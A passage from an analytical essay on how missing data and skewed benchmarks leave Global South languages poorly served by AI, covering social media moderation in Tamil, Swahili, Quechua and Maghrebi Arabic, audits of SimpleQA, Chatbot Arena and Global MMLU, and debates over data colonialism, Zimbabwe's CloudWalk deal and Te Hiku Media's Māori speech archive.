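Elswah and colleagues work with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Over 18 months they studied moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Quechua (a group of indigenous languages of the Andes) and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia). They interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

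Among the Tamil users, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 42% of the Quechua group, 41% of the Maghrebi Arabic group and 22% of the Swahili group. These figures can't show how many removals were mistakes, because nobody checked the posts against the rules. Swahili users often said they had broken the rules. The survey also had no comparison group of English speakers in a rich country.

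Several content creators in North Africa told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People across the Arab world use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist material. If most of the labelled examples containing the phrase come from terrorist videos, a classifier will learn to treat it as a warning sign. A researcher at a social media company suspected that nobody who could have spotted the problem was involved in the training.

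Arabic dialects cause further errors. The word "qar'a" means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Many people write Arabic in Latin letters and numbers, or mix it with French in a single sentence, and the training data has too few examples of either. Tamil has a similar problem. Much of its training text comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature, but users often write spoken Tamil in Latin letters.

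Harmful posts stay up in the same languages. Tamil speakers from oppressed castes said platforms ignored well-known slurs against them, partly because American rules did not list caste as a ground for harassment. Quechua moderators had to apply rules translated from English into Spanish, and harmful posts stayed up when their Quechua words had no Spanish equivalent. Some users deliberately posted in Quechua what they expected platforms to remove in Spanish.

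Users who distrust moderation software can make it less accurate by changing how they spell words. To avoid removal, Tamil writers put spaces or asterisks inside words, and Arabic writers leave out the dots that distinguish letters. Unless the company keeps adding these spellings to its training data, abusive users can also evade the classifier more easily.

### Missing data, too few moderators or too little money?

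Platform staff told Elswah and colleagues that moderation tools for these languages were difficult and expensive to build because there was so little training data. Outside researchers agreed that data was scarce, which is a serious obstacle for them because they have to collect posts themselves and often rely on students to label them.

A platform with millions of users in a language already has their posts. It mainly lacks labels for training a moderation filter, and it can pay people to provide them. Developers looking for Greenlandic text for pretraining, by contrast, may find that very little has been written.

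Pay and workload figures from the studies give a rough idea of what labelling would cost. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, and those in North Africa earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month. At 800 items a day, one person could label 100,000 posts in about six months for less than $4,000 in wages. More careful work, with three people labelling every post at a quarter of that speed, would cost about $43,000 in wages. The true cost would be higher, because slang changes and each dialect needs its own examples, but it would still be small for a company of Meta's size.

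Moderators' knowledge of the language and dialect matters as much as their number. Companies often ask Arabic speakers from any country to label or moderate any dialect, so a Tunisian may have to judge posts from the Gulf. Kenyans do most Swahili moderation, including for Tanzania. Some moderators in the Tamil study received posts machine-translated into English and weren't told the original language. These workers' decisions also become training examples for classifiers, which can learn to repeat their mistakes.

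Moderators also make errors because they have to work fast. Reviewing 700 to 1,000 items in an eight-hour day leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each, even without breaks. Moderators described anxiety, depression and insomnia from the material they had to watch, and when experienced moderators leave, their replacements have to learn the rules. Former moderators have brought two cases against Meta in Kenya, where a court postponed its ruling in February 2026, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026).

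Commercial priorities help explain both the missing labels and the working conditions. A policy manager at an American platform said the company considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure. One major company had no moderators who spoke indigenous languages until a few years ago. Researchers in several of the regions had already built datasets and lists of slurs, but few companies seemed to use them. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts on the same four languages and also looked for systemic causes beyond a shortage of data.

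Most of this evidence comes from interviews with people who were unhappy with the platforms, and the companies keep their budgets and error rates secret, so nobody outside can calculate how much each cause contributes. But missing data looks more like a result of the companies' priorities here than an independent cause, because they can buy labeled data and hire speakers of these languages.

Even with better data, companies would still have to decide which rules to apply. TikTok allows Kenyan users to post videos about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removes such videos when they come from Tanzania. A classifier trained on Swahili posts without country labels could not learn this distinction. But adapting rules to each country can silence people who challenge local norms, for example on women's rights. American companies say they apply the same rules everywhere partly to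 resist pressure from governments.

The experience of JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with three million users, suggests that platforms can moderate well even when training data is scarce. It relies mainly on human moderators, who handle posts from their own countries, and Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied. It handles the same language as the big platforms with far less money, though it also has far fewer posts to check.

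## Do the tests used to judge AI show the gap or hide it?

Researchers found most of the gaps described so far by building tests to look for them. The benchmarks that companies quote when they release a model are usually more general and can leave out the same communities that are missing from the training data.

### How a score can rise while some people get worse answers

Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions about the United States and Europe, 100 about India and none about Ethiopia. With invented results for two models, the scores might look like this:

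| Subject | Questions in the benchmark | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Europe | 900 | 60% | 80% |
| India | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Ethiopia | 0 | 20% | 15% |
| Benchmark score | 1,000 | 59% | 77% |

The score rises by 18 points, although the newer model is no better on India and worse on Ethiopia. If the developer added 20 questions about Ethiopia, the score would still rise almost as much, from 58.2% to 75.8%. A separate score for Ethiopia would show the decline, but a drop from four correct answers to three could easily be chance. The developer would need several hundred questions about Ethiopia to detect a five-point drop with any confidence.

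Companies often announce progress as a single figure. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. These scores don't show which countries the additional correct answers were about.

### Why gaps in tests are easy to miss

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, argue in *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023) that gaps in evaluation data may be an even bigger problem than gaps in training data, because they are harder to detect. A model that has learned little about a group will do badly on a test that covers that group, and the developer can investigate, but if the test also leaves the group out, the developer sees no bad result to investigate.

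One of their examples is software that reads street signs for driverless cars in four countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. A developer who tests it only on American signs can't tell whether it works on British signs, which follow a different system.

Another example is a filter for hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of Portuguese-language posts would be mostly Brazilian, with few from Angola or Mozambique. The word "bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal, so a filter that does well on Brazilian posts could remove harmless posts from Portugal. Bergman and colleagues point out that the number of examples a test needs from each community depends on how its speech differs as well as on its population. A representation ratio of 1 is a poor target for a test because a small group's proportional share may be too few examples to measure performance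 for that group.

The researchers also reviewed 32 papers from the 2022 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About a third built on or combined existing datasets, and about a third collected data from the web. Both methods can carry gaps in the existing data into new tests.

Gaps in tests can still be easier to find than gaps in training data. The leading companies keep their training data secret, but anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark and count them.

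### The 117 questions about Colombian towns

Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, did this for all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company hired people to browse the web and write short questions, each with a single, indisputable answer.

The audit found 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the benchmark. Of these, 128 concern Colombia, and 117 of the Colombian questions ask for the founding date of a municipality. Zahra and colleagues traced all 117, which make up 2.7% of the benchmark, to one contributor. The other countries of the Global South account for 5.4% of the benchmark, although most of the world's people live in the Global South.

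A model could do better on the Colombian questions by memorising a list of dates, without learning anything else about the country. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a different kind of test, with 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, from constitutional to family law. Contributors wrote questions in the areas they knew best. In a count of questions by country, one of these legal questions and one question about a founding date would be equal evidence of coverage.

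*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a Google paper that introduced a corrected version of the benchmark, had already reported in general terms that the contributors' preferences led to a narrow range of sources. It also found that some of the official answers were wrong.

Zahra and colleagues also object to the rule that each question must have a single answer. A town such as Sonsón has an official founding date in a written record, which is easy to mark right or wrong. But the area also has a history from before the municipality existed, and disputed or oral accounts don't fit the format. OpenAI presents SimpleQA as a narrow test of short factual answers, which are reasonable to measure. The problem arises when a buyer or an official treats the score as a measure of a model's general knowledge.

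### How far to trust the audit

The count of Colombian questions is reliable because anyone can repeat it. The audit's scores for cultural bias are much less reliable. The researchers scored each question for six faults, such as assuming a Western point of view or excluding oral knowledge. A question could receive up to two points for each fault, or 12 in all. A simple program did the first round of scoring, and the average was 1.78.

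More than half of that average comes from one fault, reliance on English-language sources, for which every question received one point. According to the paper's summary, every question requires English sources. But under the rubric, a question that can be answered only from English sources would receive two points, while one point means that alternatives exist.

As a check, two people independently scored 52 questions. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.94 for whether a question demands a single answer, but −0.40 for whether it omits the Global South or presents it from a colonial viewpoint. The two people therefore agreed less often than chance would predict on the fault most relevant to missing communities, even after discussing their differences.

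The audit also finds more faults in questions about the Global South than in those about richer countries. This comparison is unreliable because it is supposed to exclude the 128 Colombian questions, but its three groups add up to 4,326, the total with those questions included.

The team also wrote 50 questions of its own on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. These averaged 0.64 points, 1.14 lower than SimpleQA. One point of that difference comes from the fault for English sources, which every SimpleQA question received and none of the new ones did. Since the same people wrote the rubric and the questions, the result mainly shows that they could write questions to suit the rubric.

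### Who votes in Chatbot Arena

Some tests rank models by people's votes instead of checking replies against fixed answers. In Chatbot Arena, people type a question, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. If most voters write in English, a model can rank highly by pleasing English speakers, even if it writes poor Hindi.

Zahra and colleagues found that 76.3% of 600 conversations sampled from a public collection were in English. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian for one conversation each. Chance could move the English figure by about three points either way. A bigger concern is that the collection dates from 2023, so the site's users may have changed since. The study also covered what people typed but not how they voted, and an English prompt may have come from Lagos or Delhi.

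The audit compares the 76.3% with English speakers' share of internet users, which it gives as 25.9% and credits to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. But the 25.9% matches Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020), a table for 31 March 2020 that lists the ITU as only one of several sources. The audit's figures for Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian also match the table. Its 4.8% for Hindi must come from elsewhere, because the table has no entry for Hindi.

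Internet World Stats assigns each person one language, unlike OBDILCI. Funredes' *Indicators of Languages in the Internet* (2022) compares the 25.9% with OBDILCI's estimate at the time, 14.8%, which has since risen to 15.5%. English is overrepresented in the sample by a factor of 2.9 against the 25.9% baseline and 4.9 against the 15.5% baseline, so the misattribution doesn't undermine the audit's conclusion.

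### Why translating a test does not make it local

A developer testing a model in Yoruba often translates an English benchmark. The most popular choice is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined what such a translation measures and produced the 42-language version that Anthropic used for the scores given earlier.

Two hundred annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, with at least three people reviewing each one. They marked 28% as "culturally sensitive", meaning that a correct answer depends on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that need regional knowledge, 84.9% concern North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the cultural labels, Latin American culture for 1.3% and African cultures for 1.1%. Among the questions on Western culture,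 73.9% require knowledge of the United States.

Translating a test does not make its content local. If a question about American accounting rules is translated into Yoruba, a correct answer shows that the model can read Yoruba and knows the American rules, but a bookkeeper in Ibadan needs the Nigerian ones. One of MMLU's subjects, on moral judgement, requires answers based on the moral standards of the United States. Even in a perfect translation, a model would lose marks for applying local standards.

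The label "culturally sensitive" can therefore mislead. In the full test, most models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, partly because many of the others were hard science and medical questions. When Singh and colleagues used a smaller version with equal numbers of each kind, the culturally sensitive questions were harder. In both versions, a high score on them mainly reflects knowledge of Western countries.

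Model rankings also depend on which questions a test includes. The researchers ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the overall rankings, an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language occurred on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest. Some of this difference would appear even if culture had no effect. Only 792 questions are culturally sensitive, so chance affects those rankings more. The other 2,058 make up most of the full set, so rankings on them would be closer to the overall rankings anyway. More than half of the culturally sensitive questions are also in the humanities, so a model may have moved up because it is good at history or philosophy. The results therefore don't show how much of the movement is due to culture.

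The quality of the translations varies as well. Professionals translated or corrected the questions in 14 languages, and volunteers corrected some of the questions in another 11. The other 16 languages, including Hausa and Igbo, have only machine translations. Poor translation may explain some of the low scores in Igbo.

### Tests written from local sources

The alternative is to write test questions in the local language from the start. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from sources such as local encyclopaedias, official documents and folklore websites. *MSQA* found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a model trained mainly on English could have learned few of these answers from English pages.

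The rankings differed from those on SimpleQA. Among the models that the researchers compared on both, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus fell from second place to eighth, and GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. Models with similar overall scores also had very different strengths, as with one from Anthropic and one from the Chinese company ByteDance:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.7 | Seed-2.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
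| All 11 languages | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| English | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Korean | 62.8 | 45.2 |
| Indonesian | 61.3 | 45.2 |
| Russian | 30.8 | 57.5 |
| Thai | 16.9 | 45.9 |
| Chinese | 11.3 | 50.7 |

Buyers in Bangkok and Jakarta should choose different models, but they couldn't tell that from the overall scores. Claude's low scores don't necessarily reflect less knowledge, because the scoring penalises models for not giving a definite answer. Claude gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions, compared with 2.8% for Seed. It also gave the fewest wrong answers of the 21 models tested, which may matter more than the score to someone who can't check the answers.

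The questions vary in difficulty between languages, so the table is better for comparing two models in Thai than for comparing one model's Thai with its Korean. ByteDance staff helped create the benchmark, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first, also marked the answers. The researchers set strict rules for marking, but a test without these connections would be more convincing.

*MSQA* also leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and every African language, including Swahili. Writing questions locally requires native speakers, local sources and several rounds of checking, so the languages with the least text are again the hardest to cover. Nwatu and colleagues found no dataset for most combinations of country and language task, so developers have no local data to test with in those cases.

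### Who checks the systems already in use

A benchmark tests a model before anyone relies on it for a particular job. To find out how a welfare or hospital system treats the people it scores, someone has to audit it in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in the past ten years, and perhaps 10 to 15 under a stricter definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

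The few audits are unevenly spread. The team found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In South Asia it found three academic audits, all of commercial face or speech software in India. Eticas itself completed three audits in Latin America, but the organisations that commissioned them published only one, of the Brazilian hospital system Robot Laura. The child-welfare audit and the audit of a job-matching system stayed private.

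The two totals can't be used to calculate a rate of auditing, because nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still running and the audits come from a much larger area. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the Global South is far behind richer countries, but the British government study they cite counted firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom (524), not published audits. Rich countries may publish few audits too. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, yet fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the law published one.

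They attribute the shortage to money, arguing that people learn to audit when someone pays for audits, and that no major funder of AI in the Global South requires an independent evaluation for its grants or loans. They estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it from about a dozen institutions. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance.

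Eticas's own work gives this explanation some support. With funding from a German development programme, Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a farming chatbot used in Kenya and India. Small teams did the work on modest budgets and found something to improve in every system. Cost therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though these were lighter checks than full audits.

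Eticas is an audit organisation and would gain from compulsory audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors. The explanation could still be right, but some of Eticas's examples suggest other obstacles. The two unpublished audits had funding, but the public learned nothing from them at the time.

Auditors can also struggle to get access to the systems. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups had to go to court before experts could examine the city's face recognition system. The examination showed that the system, which was legally limited to searching for people on a list of fugitives, had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on it. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but could not get access and published its methods and human rights findings instead.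 A funder that pays for an audit would also need to secure access to the system and the right to publish the results.

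## Is inclusion always better than absence?

A community that supplies more training data may get better translation, speech recognition or medical software. It may also become easier to monitor, and a company may charge it for products built from its own language. Writers on the subject disagree about whether absence from a dataset wrongs people in itself or matters only because of the harm it causes them. They also disagree about whether inclusion can leave people worse off.

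### Absence as a wrong in itself

In 2016 the artist Mimi Onuoha made *The Library of Missing Datasets*, a physical catalogue of information that nobody has collected. In a statement for The Future of Indeterminacy, Onuoha says that the word "missing" implies "both a lack and an ought". Nobody would say that Nigerian court records are missing from a collection of French recipes, for example. People have compiled every word of the musical *Hamilton* and yearly estimates of how many hot dogs Americans eat. In a video quoted by AIGA Eye on Design, Onuoha says that the gaps amid so much data nearly always involve the interests of the most vulnerable.

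This makes absence a symptom of neglect. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) argues that people can be wronged specifically as knowers, which suggests that absence could also be a wrong. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice, as when a jury discounts a witness for being Black. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts a group needs to explain its experience. Before "sexual harassment" was a familiar term, a woman who left a job because of it had trouble saying what had happened to her.

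Something similar can happen with AI. A quality filter that gives lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious jobs discounts what they know. If a platform's harassment rules don't mention caste, a Tamil user has no category for reporting a caste slur.

The sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses the word "epistemicide" for the destruction of whole systems of knowledge, as when colonial governments pushed aside local medicine and law and treated European science as the only real knowledge.

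Together these ideas support the following argument. People deserve equal standing as knowers, and AI systems increasingly affect whose knowledge others encounter. Poverty, colonial school policies and crude filters keep some communities' knowledge out of those systems, regardless of its value. Their members therefore have less standing as knowers, even if AI systems serve all of them well in another language.

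One objection to calling absence an injustice is that nobody is disbelieved when a crawler misses a page. Fricker's jurors dismiss testimony they have heard, but nobody has dismissed a boatbuilder whose skills never reached the web. The concept of hermeneutical injustice partly meets this objection, because it requires no prejudiced listener, only a group with too little say in forming the concepts everyone uses. But it applies only to absences that come from disadvantage. A community that keeps its ceremonial songs private suffers no injustice when they are missing from a chatbot's training data.

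Santos's charge is harder to apply, because leaving a story out of a dataset doesn't destroy it. The charge would fit if people came to rely on AI systems instead of the elders who tell the story, but the evidence that knowledge is narrowing in this way is mixed.

Equal standing also requires more than being in the data. Onuoha made a second version of the library about Black Americans. In The Glass Room's *The Library of Missing Data Sets 2.0*, the artist calls them "both over-collected and under-represented." They often appear in datasets but seldom control them.

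### Colonial patterns in AI

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, trace this lack of control to colonial history. They use "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, including power over what counts as knowledge. They find these patterns in five areas of AI: automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, international rule-making and development projects.

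Their example of testing is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They report that it tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain, and that it chose the two countries partly for their weaker data protection laws. The dates only partly fit this account, since the 2016 American election that made the company notorious came before the Kenyan one.

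Mohamed and colleagues describe three approaches to decolonising knowledge, and each leads to different advice about training data. People who want to stop imitating the West might build models from local sources in local languages. Others would keep existing knowledge and add to it, for instance by training an American model on more Yoruba text. A third group would ask, before anyone collects data, who is left out and whose interests the project serves.

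*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) focuses on companies. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge of the continent's population. Imported tools may also address the wrong problem. Birhane cites a study which found that mammograms, though successful in rich countries, are not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available, so physical examination serves them better, and even a perfectly representative collection of African mammograms would not change that.

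Birhane rejects the business model of the large technology companies, not AI itself. She praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants, and argues that good data could expose gender inequalities in Ethiopia.

The obvious objection to comparing technology companies with colonial powers is that colonial powers killed people and seized land, while technology companies mostly offer services that people choose to use. Birhane acknowledges that their methods differ but claims that they share a desire to dominate. Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into powerful centres and weak peripheries can oversimplify people's lives.

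A simpler explanation for some of their examples is that companies test products wherever the law is weak. Colonial history may help explain why the law is weak in some countries, but a government can pass a data protection law without settling that question.

### When better data leaves the problem in place

Data can include a group and still describe its members wrongly. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and other experts who work with marginalised Indian communities. Fairness methods developed in the West usually assume that each record describes one person. In India, women often borrow phones, and men often answer household surveys on women's behalf, so a woman's record may describe somebody else.

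Popular lending apps judged applicants partly by whether they phoned their parents every day and had more than 58 contacts. Interviewees said such models were designed with middle-class men in mind, although many studies show that women repay small loans at high rates. Some women took out loans in the names of male relatives to avoid the bias they expected. If a lender retrained its model on these loans, the women's good repayment records would count in favour of men.

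More data from the same people can make things worse. Apps that map how safe an area is for women appeared to rely on middle-class users, who tended to mark Muslim areas, slums and the neighbourhoods of Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) as unsafe. More reports from these users would make the map look better supported but no fairer. A face recognition service used by police in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars. Indian film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, but an audit by country would still count these photographs as more Indian data.

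Sambasivan and colleagues, who worked at Google, conclude that adjusting a model to be fair in India can be "window dressing" if the people it is used to judge have no way to challenge it. One interviewee described communities that don't know whom to ask when their welfare payments stop. The researchers suggest that developers involve these communities and draw on Indian ideas of justice, such as reservations, the constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups.

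The misattributed records call for better data, such as surveys that question women directly. A defender of inclusion could say the same of most of these examples, but a better survey wouldn't give anyone a right of appeal. The study is a good source on how such failures happen, but not on how common they are, because it interviewed experts, in English, rather than the people affected.

*Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that even the most complete dataset reflects a viewpoint. A developer who wants more pictures of non-Western places may collect tourists' photographs, or museum images whose labels repeat a colonial account of the people who made the objects. The Arabic word "shaheed", or martyr, raises a similar problem. Platforms have censored it as harmful, but Arabic speakers also use it for people who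 died of illness. Collecting more posts that contain the word wouldn't settle whose interpretation the labels should follow.

The article suggests recording who took each picture, letting annotators debate disputed labels, and giving a single object several descriptions. For a drum made by the Akan people of West Africa, one label could describe its connection with the slave trade and another its place in daily life today. The article also says that a system representing every culture perfectly isn't even desirable, partly because cultures keep changing. Some datasets are still less partial than others. Photographs by residents of Lahore also reflect a viewpoint, but they would show much of what tourists' photographs leave out.

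### Absence as a cost

On the instrumental view, absence matters only where it leaves somebody poorer, less safe or worse served, because AI systems are tools and people should judge a tool by what it does for them. This view is appealing because it sets priorities. A medical chatbot that can't recognize the local name of a drug needs fixing before one that can't recognize a folk song.

There may also be a case for serving people in a language they share with others. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the political philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues for speeding up the spread of English as a common language, because it would let ordinary people as well as elites take part in discussion across borders. He also thinks native English speakers should share the cost, and that communities may protect their own languages in their own territories. His argument is about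 people learning languages, but it also applies to AI, where supporting each extra language costs money.

Suppose 100,000 people speak a small language and 70,000 of them also read the national language well. A health chatbot costs $200,000 to provide in the national language and another $1 million to provide in the small one. The national version costs less than $3 for each of the 70,000 people it can serve. Adding the small language costs about $33 for each of the other 30,000. If good advice is worth $20 to each of them, adding the language costs $400,000 more than the benefit it provides.

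But the people who can't read the national language are probably older and poorer, and may have no other source of advice. If advice is worth $50 to each of them, adding their language gains $500,000. Even at $20 a person, the small-language version would be worth building if transfer from a related language cut its cost to $500,000.

The number of people a shared language leaves out therefore matters a great deal. Sambasivan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of Indians understand English. Hindi would reach many more people but still exclude much of the country.

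*African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised* (Chukura, 2026) describes a harm that counts on this view. Anthropic's Claude could not translate a basic Ugandan tenancy agreement from English into Juba Arabic, the most widely spoken language in South Sudan. Uganda hosts almost a million South Sudanese refugees, some of whom presumably need to understand such agreements. The translation attempt was one person's trial, so it doesn't show how often translation fails. Chukura also complains that Claude could give only a few short paragraphs on the history of Chukura's own people, the Shilluk of South Sudan. On a strictly instrumental view, that matters much less than the failed translation.

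The main objection is that a language could disappear while its speakers got excellent service in another one. An instrumentalist can answer that if people value their language, losing it is a harm to be counted like any other. That seems right, but it makes priorities harder to set, because nobody knows how to weigh a language against a shorter queue at a clinic. It also leaves a disagreement about later generations: if the grandchildren don't miss the language, an instrumentalist would see no loss to them, while Santos would see a system of knowledge destroyed.

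### Inclusion on the collector's terms

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that being included can itself be a form of exploitation, which they call data colonialism. Just as colonial powers treated land and labour as theirs to take, they say, companies now treat daily life as a raw material, recording what people say and do and turning the records into products to sell. On this view, a campaign to include a community missing from training data helps companies reach an untapped supply of that material.

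One weakness of the comparison is that a farmer who loses land can't use it any more, but a community still has its recordings after somebody copies them. It may lose the power to refuse and the chance to profit. If a company trains a speech recogniser on the copies and releases it for free, the community may find no customers for its own product. Speakers would still gain a free tool, so it isn't clear that they are worse off overall.

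*Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) examines what happens after a company admits that its product harms some group and promises to "do better" with more inclusive data. Discussion turns to improving the product, and people stop asking whether anyone should build it. The same company carries out the repair, collects more data and earns praise, while the group comes to depend on that company for recognition. Hoffmann notes a "near total absence" of the word "no" in discussions of data ethics. In one of the paper's examples, low-wage workers diversified a set of faces by secretly photographing homeless people and students, who had no choice about being included.

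Someone misidentified by police software may reasonably want a more accurate system now, regardless of how it affects the balance of power. Hoffmann accepts that some inclusive changes reduce harm to individuals but argues that they don't address its causes. GenderIT describes a similar tension among feminists, who want better data about women but distrust the surveillance that collecting it can involve.

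The strength of the argument depends on what the system does. A patient of African ancestry benefits from a genetic score that works, and refusing to build one would not protect anyone from a badly designed clinic. A protester may be safer if face recognition works poorly, but an innocent bystander may not be.

### Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk

In March 2018 the government of Zimbabwe signed a partnership with CloudWalk, a Chinese face recognition company. According to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020), the agreement provided for a large face recognition programme and let CloudWalk train its software on Zimbabwean citizens' data. Officials said the programme would preserve "law and order". Zimbabwe had no data protection law. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*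 reports that CloudWalk's chief executive said the company needed enough data to adapt its technology to Black faces.

This would add African faces to data that had few, which counts as progress by the usual measures. But the agreement gave citizens no say, and it was likely to make the state better able to identify them. During the 2018 election, the authorities were already collecting voters' photographs and fingerprints. Party agents then went door to door recording the serial numbers of registration slips, and a local group said the agents told some voters that this would reveal how they had voted.

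It is much less certain what CloudWalk received. MISA Zimbabwe's *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018) called the details of the government's agreements with China "sketchy" and took its account of this one from a Chinese newspaper. Before the election, CloudWalk was still training on data it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. A later Biometric Update article, *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, contradicts itself. According to its headline, CloudWalk has the faces, but according to its first sentence, the company is only getting closer to having them. The case is good evidence of what a government was willing to trade, but it doesn't establish that CloudWalk received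 the faces.

The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* adds that the government eventually realised how valuable its citizens' data was to China and demanded a better deal. This led another Chinese company, Hikvision, to make an offer. A higher price for the state would not have given the people in the photographs any more control.

### Why Te Hiku Media kept its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. Since 1990 it has recorded many older native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. It began building speech recognition because transcribing thousands of hours by hand was slow. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, says large companies had not yet seen an economic opportunity in the language, so Te Hiku had to build its own models.

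Companies later tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's data, but it refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, who now runs the organisation, recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of Māori grandparents. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes him as saying, "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service."

Te Hiku Media (2022), in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, gives further reasons. The organisation regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and believes it has duties to the speakers, their ancestors and their descendants. Its licence requires that any benefit return to the people the data came from. It also refuses to release the data for anyone to use because it says most Māori lack the money and equipment to benefit from open technology, while large companies have plenty of both.

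It had also learned from experience to be wary of promises. In 2017 a campaign by Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app to help people pronounce them. According to Waatea News (2022), Google then told its partners that it couldn't deliver the app because its voice platform couldn't recognise te reo Māori.

Te Hiku kept control of its data and still built a speech recogniser. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, cites a report that the recogniser is 92% accurate and does better than those of large companies, but gives no details of the test. Te Hiku trains its models only on recordings whose contributors have consented, and its archive holds around 1,000 hours, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

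OpenAI had more Māori audio than that. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in September 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. If the accuracy figures are right, known speakers and careful transcripts made up for having less audio. Some of the web audio labelled as Māori may also have been in another language, since software often mislabels small languages.

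The Māori share of Whisper's audio was about 0.2%. New Zealand's census counts a little over 200,000 people who can hold a conversation in te reo Māori, or roughly 0.0025% of the world's population. The representation ratio is therefore about 80, far higher than for English on the web. Te Hiku's staff were still angry. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), they asked where OpenAI had found its indigenous data and who had given it the right to use it. The ratio doesn't capture that complaint because it doesn't show who agreed to supply the data.

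Whisper also shows the limits of refusing, because Te Hiku could withhold its own archive but couldn't keep the language out of other people's models. Most communities couldn't copy Te Hiku's approach either. Mahelona puts its funding at $15 million, and few small languages have decades of recordings. Te Hiku also acknowledges that communities sometimes hide knowledge so well that their own members can't learn it. Because 84% of its tribes' members live outside the Far North, Te Hiku put its archive online, on a platform it controls.

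### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

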